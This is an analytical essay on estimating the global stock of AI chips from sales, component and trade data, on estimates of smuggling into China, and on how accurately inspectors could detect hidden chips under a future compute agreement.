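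The Chinese designer Cambricon is unusual in reporting unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, about 110,000 of them for data centres. Epoch AI has no revenue figures for Huawei, a much larger producer, and relies on other analysts' estimates, which vary widely. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. The low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000 but describes its ranges for Huawei as "relatively unprincipled" in a note in its quarterly data.

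The companies that Epoch AI tracks had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of it in that year. Epoch AI believes that other designers' chips add less than 10 percent to the world's stock. It does not subtract retired chips, but this matters little while most of the stock is so new.

The total also depends on when a chip starts to count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes one quarter between sale and operation, which reduces the 20 million sold to about 16 million in use. Sales are growing so fast that even this short delay makes a large difference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power sold each quarter was still doubling every nine months in October 2026. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Two governments could therefore make honest declarations that differ by a fifth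 if one counted chips on delivery and the other counted them three months later, when they were running.

### How close the estimates have come

The estimates can be tested against the unit totals that companies occasionally disclose. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals for two generations of chips, Hopper (the H100 and H200) and Blackwell, excluding sales to China. In February 2026 Amazon gave a figure for its Trainium2 chip.

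| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8 percent |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15 percent |
| Amazon Trainium2, to about the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79 percent |

(Huang actually said 6 million Blackwells, but was counting the two dies in each chip separately.)

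The two Nvidia errors nearly cancel, giving a combined total of 6.84 million against Huang's 7 million. This may be because Epoch AI assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, which would affect the totals for each generation more than the overall count. But Epoch AI had raised its assumed Hopper prices partly because of Huang's disclosure, which explains some of the agreement and means the Hopper result was not a blind test like the one at Trawsfynydd.

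Epoch AI's Trainium2 estimate was a blind test, published a month before Amazon's disclosure, and it was too high. In a note to its January data, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that shipments had exceeded 2 million. Amazon makes these chips for its own data centres, so Epoch AI had no sales revenue to start from. It instead used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two large sites in Indiana and Mississippi held about a million chips, then guessed what share of Amazon's total was at those sites. Its later version of this calculation gives a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which only just includes the true figure at its lower end.

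Counting from sales thus worked much better than counting from buildings. The sample is small, but it suggests that satellite images may be a poor way to count the chips of a company or government that builds its own chips.

Ordinary mistakes also affect the estimates. Epoch AI has fixed a bug in its Nvidia model, and a revision to its TPU model raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by about 5 percent. Epoch AI found these errors while it still had all its inputs and could rerun the calculation.

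### Counting wafers, packages and memory

Epoch AI uses a second model to check whether the industry made enough parts for all these chips. It estimates the supply of logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, using a different method for each.

| Component | How Epoch AI estimates the supply |
|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC's revenue from its most advanced processes, divided by the price of a wafer and by TSMC's share of the market |
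| Packaging | Analysts' figures for capacity at the end of each year, with a straight line between them |
| Memory | A memory maker's revenue, divided by its share of the market |

To work out how much of this supply AI chips used, it takes the number of chips from its sales data and multiplies by the parts in each. It also allows for failures in manufacturing. For packaging, for example,

wafers used = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share that survive packaging)

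The model assigns these wafers to an earlier date than the sale, because packaging starts about eight weeks before the finished chip ships.

The component model takes its number of chips from the sales data, so it can only test whether that number is physically possible, not provide a second count. It is better at catching overestimates than underestimates. In 2025 the four designers it covers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) appear to have used about 87 percent of the packaging and 90 percent of the memory. If the sales data had overstated their chips by more than about 11 percent, the chips would have required more memory than was made. An underestimate would only have enlarged the category called "Other", which also includes unused capacity and chips from other designers.

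Even a large overestimate for one company could pass this test. Amazon's chips used only about 6 percent of the memory in 2025. If the estimate of their number had been 80 percent too high, as in the first Trainium2 estimate, the four designers' estimated share of the memory would have risen from 90 to about 95 percent, which is still possible.

The supply figures come from separate sources, and some comparisons with them are reassuring. The bank JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 187,000. But for Google's chips that year, JP Morgan estimated 70,000 wafers and Epoch AI 51,000. JP Morgan may have included other Broadcom customers in its Google figure, but it doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell how much of its evidence overlaps with Epoch AI's.

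The "Other" category can sometimes reveal stockpiling. It rose to 36 percent of the world's memory supply in the last quarter of 2024, just before the United States restricted memory exports to China, then fell to 15 percent. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent Chinese companies about 7 million memory stacks in December 2024 alone. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so that shipment could have supplied future production of up to 1.75 million chips. This potential production would not have appeared in any record of chip sales.

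The component model must also include chips that Nvidia had made but not sold. In 2025 Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20s, a slower chip designed for China, after the US government blocked their export. Dividing the write-down by the estimated manufacturing cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches separate reports. Reuters also reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. A count based on sales would miss these chips, though it is easy to ask a seller about its stock.

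### Attributing chips to owners

Nvidia's regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers without naming them, and many of these customers are server manufacturers. Epoch AI therefore works out who ends up with the chips from Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies account for about half its data-centre revenue. Nvidia's wording has varied, so Epoch AI has to infer which statements include Meta, which buys chips on the same scale as those companies but doesn't rent them out.

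Analysts' estimates then help to divide this half among the companies. Epoch AI adjusts them to agree with Nvidia's statements and each buyer's capital spending. It attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, and 9 percent each to Amazon and Google. It considers a share of 5 percent or less, or 15 percent or more, unlikely for Amazon or Google, which still leaves a wide range. Because the shares must add up to Nvidia's total, overestimating Amazon's share would mean underestimating another buyer's, but the estimate of the world's stock would stay the same.

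Individual estimates can differ a great deal. Meta announced in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Omdia's estimate may have covered only part of the year, and Meta never confirmed whether it carried out its plan.

Ownership is much clearer when the owner publishes figures. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported having 250,000 of them and 360 megawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2024, and then updated the capacity figure every quarter. From these reports, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of only 507,000 to 534,000. As a check, the researchers calculated that renting out its working chips should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

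Epoch AI has no full breakdown for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power, which remains after subtracting the companies it can estimate. Much of it probably belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's total, so this share comes to at least 3 million H100e. Even Nvidia does not know exactly where all its chips go. Its annual filing describes its revenue from indirect customers as "an estimation", based on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

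Customs records are another way to find out which countries the chips went to. Epoch AI combined them with data on domestic production and estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there.

Trade statistics can undercount chips, however. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that the United States should import about 15 percent of the world's chips of all kinds. But the country reported importing only $40 billion worth, or 3 percent of world imports, probably because many chips arrive inside phones and computers and customs officials don't record them as chips. AI chips often travel inside servers, so analysts would have to estimate which shipments contained them.

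### Estimating smuggling from both ends

Smugglers disguise where chips are going, so their shipments are the hardest to attribute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) makes two estimates of how many restricted chips reached China in 2024 and 2025. One starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains, and the other with the market for them inside China. Nearly all smuggled chips should pass through both stages, so the two estimates ought to agree.

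Epoch AI collected 12 cases of reported chip diversion from indictments and news investigations, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the computing power: the alleged Super Micro scheme and the chips that appear to be missing from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

Many of the allegations are unproven, and not every order is delivered. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors alleged that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, but explicitly claimed only that $510 million worth had reached China. In a smaller case, The Wire China reported that a buyer initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips through the company Hao Global, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 that reached China.

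The researchers then estimated how much smuggling had gone undetected. They assumed that journalists and investigators had found about 25 percent of all chip smuggling, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent. (A footnote gives the upper end as 60 percent.) Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so they based the median partly on the rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). For a given amount of detected smuggling, a detection rate of 10 percent implies a total eight times as large as a rate of 80 percent.

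The study's median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median is lower than the roughly 1.1 million that dividing 282,000 by 25 percent would give, because Epoch AI also allowed for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China.

**Resale.** Selling restricted chips is not illegal within China, so dealers advertise them. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25, while the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI estimated dealers' sales by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024 it assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold 204 to 12,000 chips. It also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips went through such dealers.

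The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips sold per dealer. That makes 118,000 chips, or about 144,000 after adding those that bypassed the dealers. The result depends heavily on sales per dealer, because the top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom. For both years combined, after allowing for faster chips and unusually large dealers in 2025, the median resale estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

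Epoch AI's final combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers repeatedly drew one value from each distribution and took a weighted average, giving more weight to diversion. High values raise an average more than low ones lower it, so the result is close to the higher of the two medians.

Averaging also narrows the range, because a high draw from one distribution is often paired with a lower draw from the other. This makes sense if the errors in the two estimates are independent and tend to cancel, but they are not fully independent, since five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence. If one estimate is wrong and nobody knows which, it would be safer to keep the full spread of both, which is roughly 200,000 to 2 million when they are weighted equally.

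### Why three similar estimates are not three confirmations

Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch AI's. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Its range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria then produced a longer estimate for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Epoch AI compares both models' results with its own.

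| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Based on CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | No estimate | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100e, both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

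The estimates share much of their evidence, so they support each other less than they appear to. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 to estimate 2025. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of dealers from CNAS, and generally used CNAS's range for sales per dealer too. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria also gave feedback on Epoch AI's study.

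Epoch AI's diversion estimate is the main new evidence, because it starts with specific cases outside China and doesn't use the CNAS ranges. Its range overlaps with that of the resale estimate, but this is unsurprising because both ranges are so wide. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI differ most in their estimates of H100e, because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were fast new Blackwells. Inspectors could determine the share of Blackwells by examining a sample of smuggled chips, but they would still not know how many chips were smuggled.

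Later evidence has not narrowed the range much. In September 2026, C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China (C4ADS 2026). The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, which at $25,000 per chip would be about 540 H100s, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median.

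### Megaspeed as a material balance

The Megaspeed case resembles a nuclear material balance for a single company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to news reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites.

| | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Receipts | At least 136,000 |
| Known losses and shipments | None reported |
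| Expected stock | At least 136,000 |
| Stock catalogued | About 86,000 |
| Inventory difference | At least 50,000 |

More than a third of the chips are missing from this account. Failures could explain very few of them, since at the American supercomputing centre's rate of 0.45 percent a year, Megaspeed would have replaced only about 600 chips a year. The gap is also far too large to blame on careless counting. In South Africa, by contrast, the uncertainty in measuring the tails was several times larger than the uranium discrepancy.

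But the balance doesn't show where the chips went. Some might have been in warehouses or on their way to a data centre, or Megaspeed might have sold them legally to someone else. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China. According to C4ADS, the company's complex ownership structure may have ties to China, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish where the chips are. To account for them, inspectors would need the company's shipping records and the identifiers of the chips it received, and then have to look for those chips elsewhere.

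Even this incomplete balance depended on records of Megaspeed's imports and on Nvidia's catalogue, neither of which Megaspeed controlled. No comparable pair of figures is public for most of the smaller owners whose holdings Epoch AI cannot separate.

### A known total with unknown destinations

Smuggling adds a great deal of uncertainty to estimates of China's stock but none to the world total, because Nvidia's revenue already includes the smuggled chips. Epoch AI's medians for official Nvidia sales and Chinese-made chips add up to about 1.15 million H100e by the end of 2025. Adding the 90 percent range for smuggling gives a Chinese stock of 1.4 to 2.7 million, even assuming no error in the other figures.

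The other figures are becoming less certain too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. More of China's stock therefore comes from Huawei, for which published estimates differ fourfold, whereas outsiders can estimate Nvidia's sales to within perhaps 15 percent.

The total number of AI chips sold is therefore known much better than where they went. The estimate of Nvidia's combined output was within a few percent of its chief executive's figure, though partly through luck and adjustment. But the upper end of the range for smuggling into China is more than five times the lower end. An agreement that only required measuring how fast the world's computing power was growing could use the existing estimates, but one that set a limit for each country would depend on the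 much weaker evidence about destinations.

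## How accurate a late chip count could be

A 10 percent error is hard to judge without converting it into warheads or computing power. The accuracy an agreement needs then depends on what it is meant to prevent.

### From percentages to warheads and chips

For North Korea's estimated 35 kilograms of plutonium and 750 kilograms of HEU, Göttsche's errors of 10 and 20 percent come to 3.5 and 150 kilograms. The nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker assumed in 2021 that North Korea could build a warhead with either 5 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of HEU, which gives

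3.5/5 + 150/25 = 0.7 + 6 = 6.7 warheads

This is where Göttsche's figure of around seven warheads comes from, and nearly all of it is due to the HEU. On the same assumptions, the whole stock would be enough for 37 warheads, so the error is about 18 percent of the total. Better weapon designs need less material. Göttsche thinks a moderately sophisticated device could contain as little as 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium or 12 to 15 kilograms of HEU, and at those amounts the same errors would represent enough material for 11 to 14 warheads.

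For large programmes, Göttsche gives the example of a state with 300 weapons and enough other material for 1,000 more, plus or minus 300, so the error would be as large as the declared arsenal.

For AI chips, the equivalent total is about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes its median estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100e, as roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies 22 million. That is consistent with the 20 million sold by the companies it tracks, plus up to 10 percent for other designers. A count that was off by 10 percent could miss 2.2 million H100e. By Epoch AI's median estimates, that is about three and a half times what SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) was using in December 2025 (about 615,000 H100e) and more than OpenAI was using (about 1.74 million).

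The stock has grown much larger since then. Liang's (2026) *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* reports that more than 60 very large data centres have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power in July 2026. This implies a total of about 44 million, which may be too high because some of those data centres were still under construction. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Projecting sales from the end of 2025 at that rate gives a total of about 36 million for the middle of 2026. With either total, a 10 percent error is now around 4 million H100e. The examples below use the end of 2025 because Epoch AI has estimates for individual AI developers at that date.

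### Subtracting the chips that inspectors can find

Suppose inspectors estimate production at 22 million H100e with a standard error of 10 percent, and have located 20 million with a standard error of 2 percent. (The percentages and the 20 million located are invented.) Two million are missing, with a standard error of

√(2.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 2.2 million

The table shows how the result changes if inspectors have better figures. The last column gives two standard errors, roughly the smallest gap inspectors could distinguish from zero.

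| Error in production | Error in located chips | Missing (millions of H100e) | Standard error (millions) | Smallest clear gap (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 percent | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 percent | 2 percent | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

If the production estimate has an error of 10 percent, the missing chips could total anywhere from zero to about 6.5 million H100e. Cutting that error to 0.5 percent narrows the range to 1.2 to 2.8 million, which is enough to show that some chips are missing. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty then comes from locating chips, so an even better production estimate would hardly help.

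Inspectors could probably count the chips that owners declare with an error of less than 2 percent. If 2 percent of the entries on the owners' combined list were false, inspectors could estimate that share from 3,000 random checks with a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points, or roughly 50,000 H100e. But the owners would have to supply usable lists and let inspectors examine any chip they chose.

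Chips not yet in use would cause more trouble. About 4 million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running, and inspectors who visited only working data centres would have recorded all of these as missing. To count them, inspectors would also need to visit warehouses, server factories and building sites, or wait for the chips to arrive at working data centres.

Failures would explain only a small part of a gap of 2 million. About two-thirds of the stock was less than a year old at the end of 2025. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, owners would have replaced only about 90,000 H100e by then. Anyone counting several years later would have to account for many more discarded chips.

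### Three states of the records

Suppose inspectors try to count the same 22 million H100e several years later. Owners can show them 15 million and say they have scrapped 5 million, so 2 million are missing. The accuracy of the result now depends on the disposal records as well as the production figure. The table uses an assumed error of 2 percent for located chips. For scrapped chips, the assumed error is 2 percent with good disposal records and 30 percent without them. These figures are again invented. The table lists the resulting errors in millions of H100e.

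| Surviving records | Error in production | Error in located chips | Error in scrapped chips | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Public financial data for production, good disposal records | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Public financial data for production, no disposal records | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Full production records, no disposal records | 0.11 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

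With full records, a production error of 0.5 percent is plausible for companies that invoice their customers for each chip or server, though nobody has shown that it is achievable. Most of the owners' records would also come from a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

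That leaves about 6.4 million H100e with everyone else. If inspectors could count the five companies' chips to within 0.5 percent and the others' to within 10 percent, the error would be about 80,000 H100e for the five companies and 640,000 for the others. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their effort on the smaller owners, even though those owners hold less than a third of the chips.

**Public financial data.** In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90 percent ranges run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median, which implies a standard error of about 25 percent for a typical entry. The world total should be more accurate, because Nvidia makes over 60 percent of it and Nvidia's sales are the best documented. If the standard error were 10 percent for Nvidia's portion and 25 percent for the rest, the error in the total would be about 12 percent, so the table's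 figure of 10 percent is about right, though slightly optimistic.

Public data is much less useful for finding out who has the chips. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for SpaceXAI is 551,000 to 700,000 H100e, but for Google DeepMind it is 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. Without access to data centres or owners' records, outsiders could not locate anywhere near the 15 million H100e that the table counts as located.

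Losing old records should affect the production estimate less than the other entries. Listed companies' annual reports are public and widely copied, so investigators in 2035 should still be able to find Nvidia's revenue for 2025. Old news stories and analysts' reports about the price of each chip might be harder to find. But most of the added error would come from scrapped chips, for which there is no public total. A complete foundry list would reduce the combined error only to 1.5 million, because it would not show which chips their owners had destroyed.

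The error for scrapped chips may be more than 30 percent. A 2011 estimate of the plutonium in Hanford's waste was almost four times the American government's 1996 figure, and companies with less reason to keep track of what they discard could be just as far off.

### How chip records could disappear

US export regulations generally require exporters to keep records for five years, the same period as in IAEA safeguards agreements. A company that exported A100s in January 2022 could therefore lawfully discard the paperwork starting in January 2027. Many companies will keep records longer, as South Africa did, but inspectors could not rely on that. Epoch AI estimates that the chips typically last three to six years, so they would often outlast the paperwork.

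Resale adds owners, who may keep poor records or none. Large orders are more likely to attract attention than small ones. When a Chinese broker arranged a $120 million purchase, its size prompted Nvidia staff to inspect the site, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's smuggling study. The study also includes a college student who sold six chips. If 6,000 chips were resold in sales of that size, investigators would have to trace a thousand buyers.

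Resale revenue is also an unreliable basis for estimating the number of chips sold second-hand. In one of the study's cases, a dealer sold about 2,000 chips, originally worth roughly $50 million, for $103 million. Investigators who had only the resale revenue and divided it by the manufacturer's price would have estimated about twice as many chips as were sold.

Bankruptcy could separate chips from their records. The legal owner of a cluster is sometimes a joint venture or a company set up for a single project, and Epoch AI notes that companies use clusters as collateral for loans. If the borrower failed, lenders might sell the chips to several buyers while the logs stayed with a company that had no staff left. There is little experience of this so far because most of the stock is new.

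Records can also be false from the start. Cankaya describes a smuggling network that used falsified shipping documents and shell companies to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before American authorities shut it down in December 2025. Committing to TSMC's production list would expose later changes to the list, but not a false shipping document or certificate of destruction.

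The standard errors allow for the other kinds of loss but not for falsification. If an owner hid 2 million H100e and obtained false certificates that a recycler had shredded them, the balance would show no gap. Missing records do leave a gap, but Iraq's open balances showed that a gap doesn't prove anyone has hidden anything.

Inspectors can catch some false entries by comparing records kept by different parties. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An investigator with only the Malaysian figures would have put the trade at about a sixth of China's total and had no reason to doubt it. Losing one of two records can therefore also remove the means of checking the other.

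### Whether old errors fade

These errors might matter less than errors in plutonium accounts, because chips wear out and fall behind newer models within years. Growth also makes old chips a small part of the total. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, chips sold in the last two years make up about 91 percent of the stock. Of the 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, only about 2 million would date from before 2024. A 30 percent error in the count of those older chips would be 0.6 million H100e, less than 3 percent of the total.

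Plutonium accounts have the opposite problem, because the oldest American figures were the least accurate and none of that plutonium has become obsolete.

A hidden stock's share of the total shrinks in the same way. Suppose someone hid 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 and no chips wear out. If the world's stock tripled that year, as Epoch AI estimates, companies added about 14.7 million H100e. The table shows the hidden chips' share of the world's computing power under three assumptions about later production.

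| End of year | Additions grow 2.5 times a year | Additions stay at the 2025 level | Production stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 percent | 4.5 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 2026 | 1.7 percent | 2.7 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 2027 | 0.7 percent | 1.9 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 2028 | 0.3 percent | 1.5 percent | 4.5 percent |

Growth so far has been close to the fastest of these. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, which nearly equals the 10 percent error in the 2025 stock. Old chips are falling behind even faster at running AI agents. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

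This rate may not last. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that growth in new capacity has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips.

The argument from growth also assumes that somebody counts the new chips accurately. If nobody does, larger errors replace the old ones. At the growth rate in the table's first column, the stock would reach about 59 million H100e at the end of 2026, and a 10 percent error would be 5.9 million H100e. This is a good reason for inspectors to start monitoring production early, even if the baseline is poor.

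An agreement that stopped or capped chip production would remove most of the benefit of growth. The hidden share would stay at 4.5 percent after a complete halt, and would rise if owners scrapped their declared chips or gave them up for destruction. If inspectors also monitored all the declared chips, the hidden million could be the only large stock available for forbidden work, so its share of the world total would hardly matter.

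Owners would probably also use their chips for longer after a halt, because they could no longer replace working chips with newer ones that are cheaper to run. At a failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, about 98 percent of a hidden stock would still work after five years. Even if a tenth of the remaining chips failed every year, 59 percent would still work.

Better algorithms could make the hidden chips more dangerous even as some of them fail. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, and a tenth of the hidden chips fail every year. After three years 729,000 H100e would be left, but they could do work that would have taken 5.8 million H100e at the start. The halving is only an assumption, but the danger would grow as long as algorithms improved faster than the chips failed.

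How reassuring this growth is therefore depends on the danger. If a government fears that a rival will overtake it, a hidden stock is much less worrying once its share of the world's computing power has fallen from 4.5 to 0.3 percent. But if the government fears that somebody will build a particular dangerous system, the hidden chips are a threat whenever there are enough of them to build it, however many chips the rest of the world has. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million H100e could handle dozens of training runs at once, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

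### How large a hidden stock would matter

Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of AI computing power as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a far stricter threshold of 16 H100s. An agreement meant only to preserve a rough balance between leading developers might tolerate a hidden stock smaller than one developer's whole supply. The table shows the standard error inspectors would need to detect a hidden stock of each size at two standard errors.

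| Hidden stock to detect | H100e | Share of 22 million | Standard error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small cluster | 16 | 0.00007 percent | 8 |
| One large project | 5,000 | 0.02 percent | 2,500 |
| As much as SpaceXAI used | 615,000 | 2.8 percent | About 310,000 |
| As much as OpenAI used | 1.74 million | 7.9 percent | About 870,000 |

In the earlier example of a count made several years late, full records gave a standard error of about 335,000 H100e, so inspectors could detect a hidden stock as large as OpenAI's but might narrowly miss one as large as SpaceXAI's. With only public data for production, they could miss a stock twice the size of OpenAI's. With a perfect production list but no disposal records, the smallest gap they could detect would be about 3.1 million H100e, nearly twice OpenAI's stock.

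The total also doesn't show whether the missing chips are together. Two million H100e scattered among thousands of small companies and scrapyards would be much less useful to a violator than 100,000 in one place. The aggregate error therefore tends to overstate the size of the largest hidden cluster, although a violator might be able to combine several smaller ones.

Limits on individual countries raise a further difficulty, because the same percentage error represents more chips in a country with a larger stock. If the United States has 72 percent of the 22 million H100e and China 10 percent, as Epoch AI's trade data suggest, a 10 percent error would be about 1.6 million for the United States and 220,000 for China. The American error would equal almost three-quarters of China's stock, so China might reasonably insist on a more accurate count of American chips than the United States would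 need of Chinese ones.

In practice, the margin of error for the count of Chinese chips would be more than 10 percent, because estimates of smuggling are uncertain. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At one kilowatt per H100e, that would be at least 1.5 million H100e, near the top of Epoch AI's range, though the figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

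Subtracting the number of chips located from the number produced could not reveal a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips, let alone one of 16. The world has the equivalent of 22 million H100s, so both figures would have to be accurate to about one part in ten thousand. Inspectors enforcing such a limit would have to trace individual chips and search for undeclared sites.
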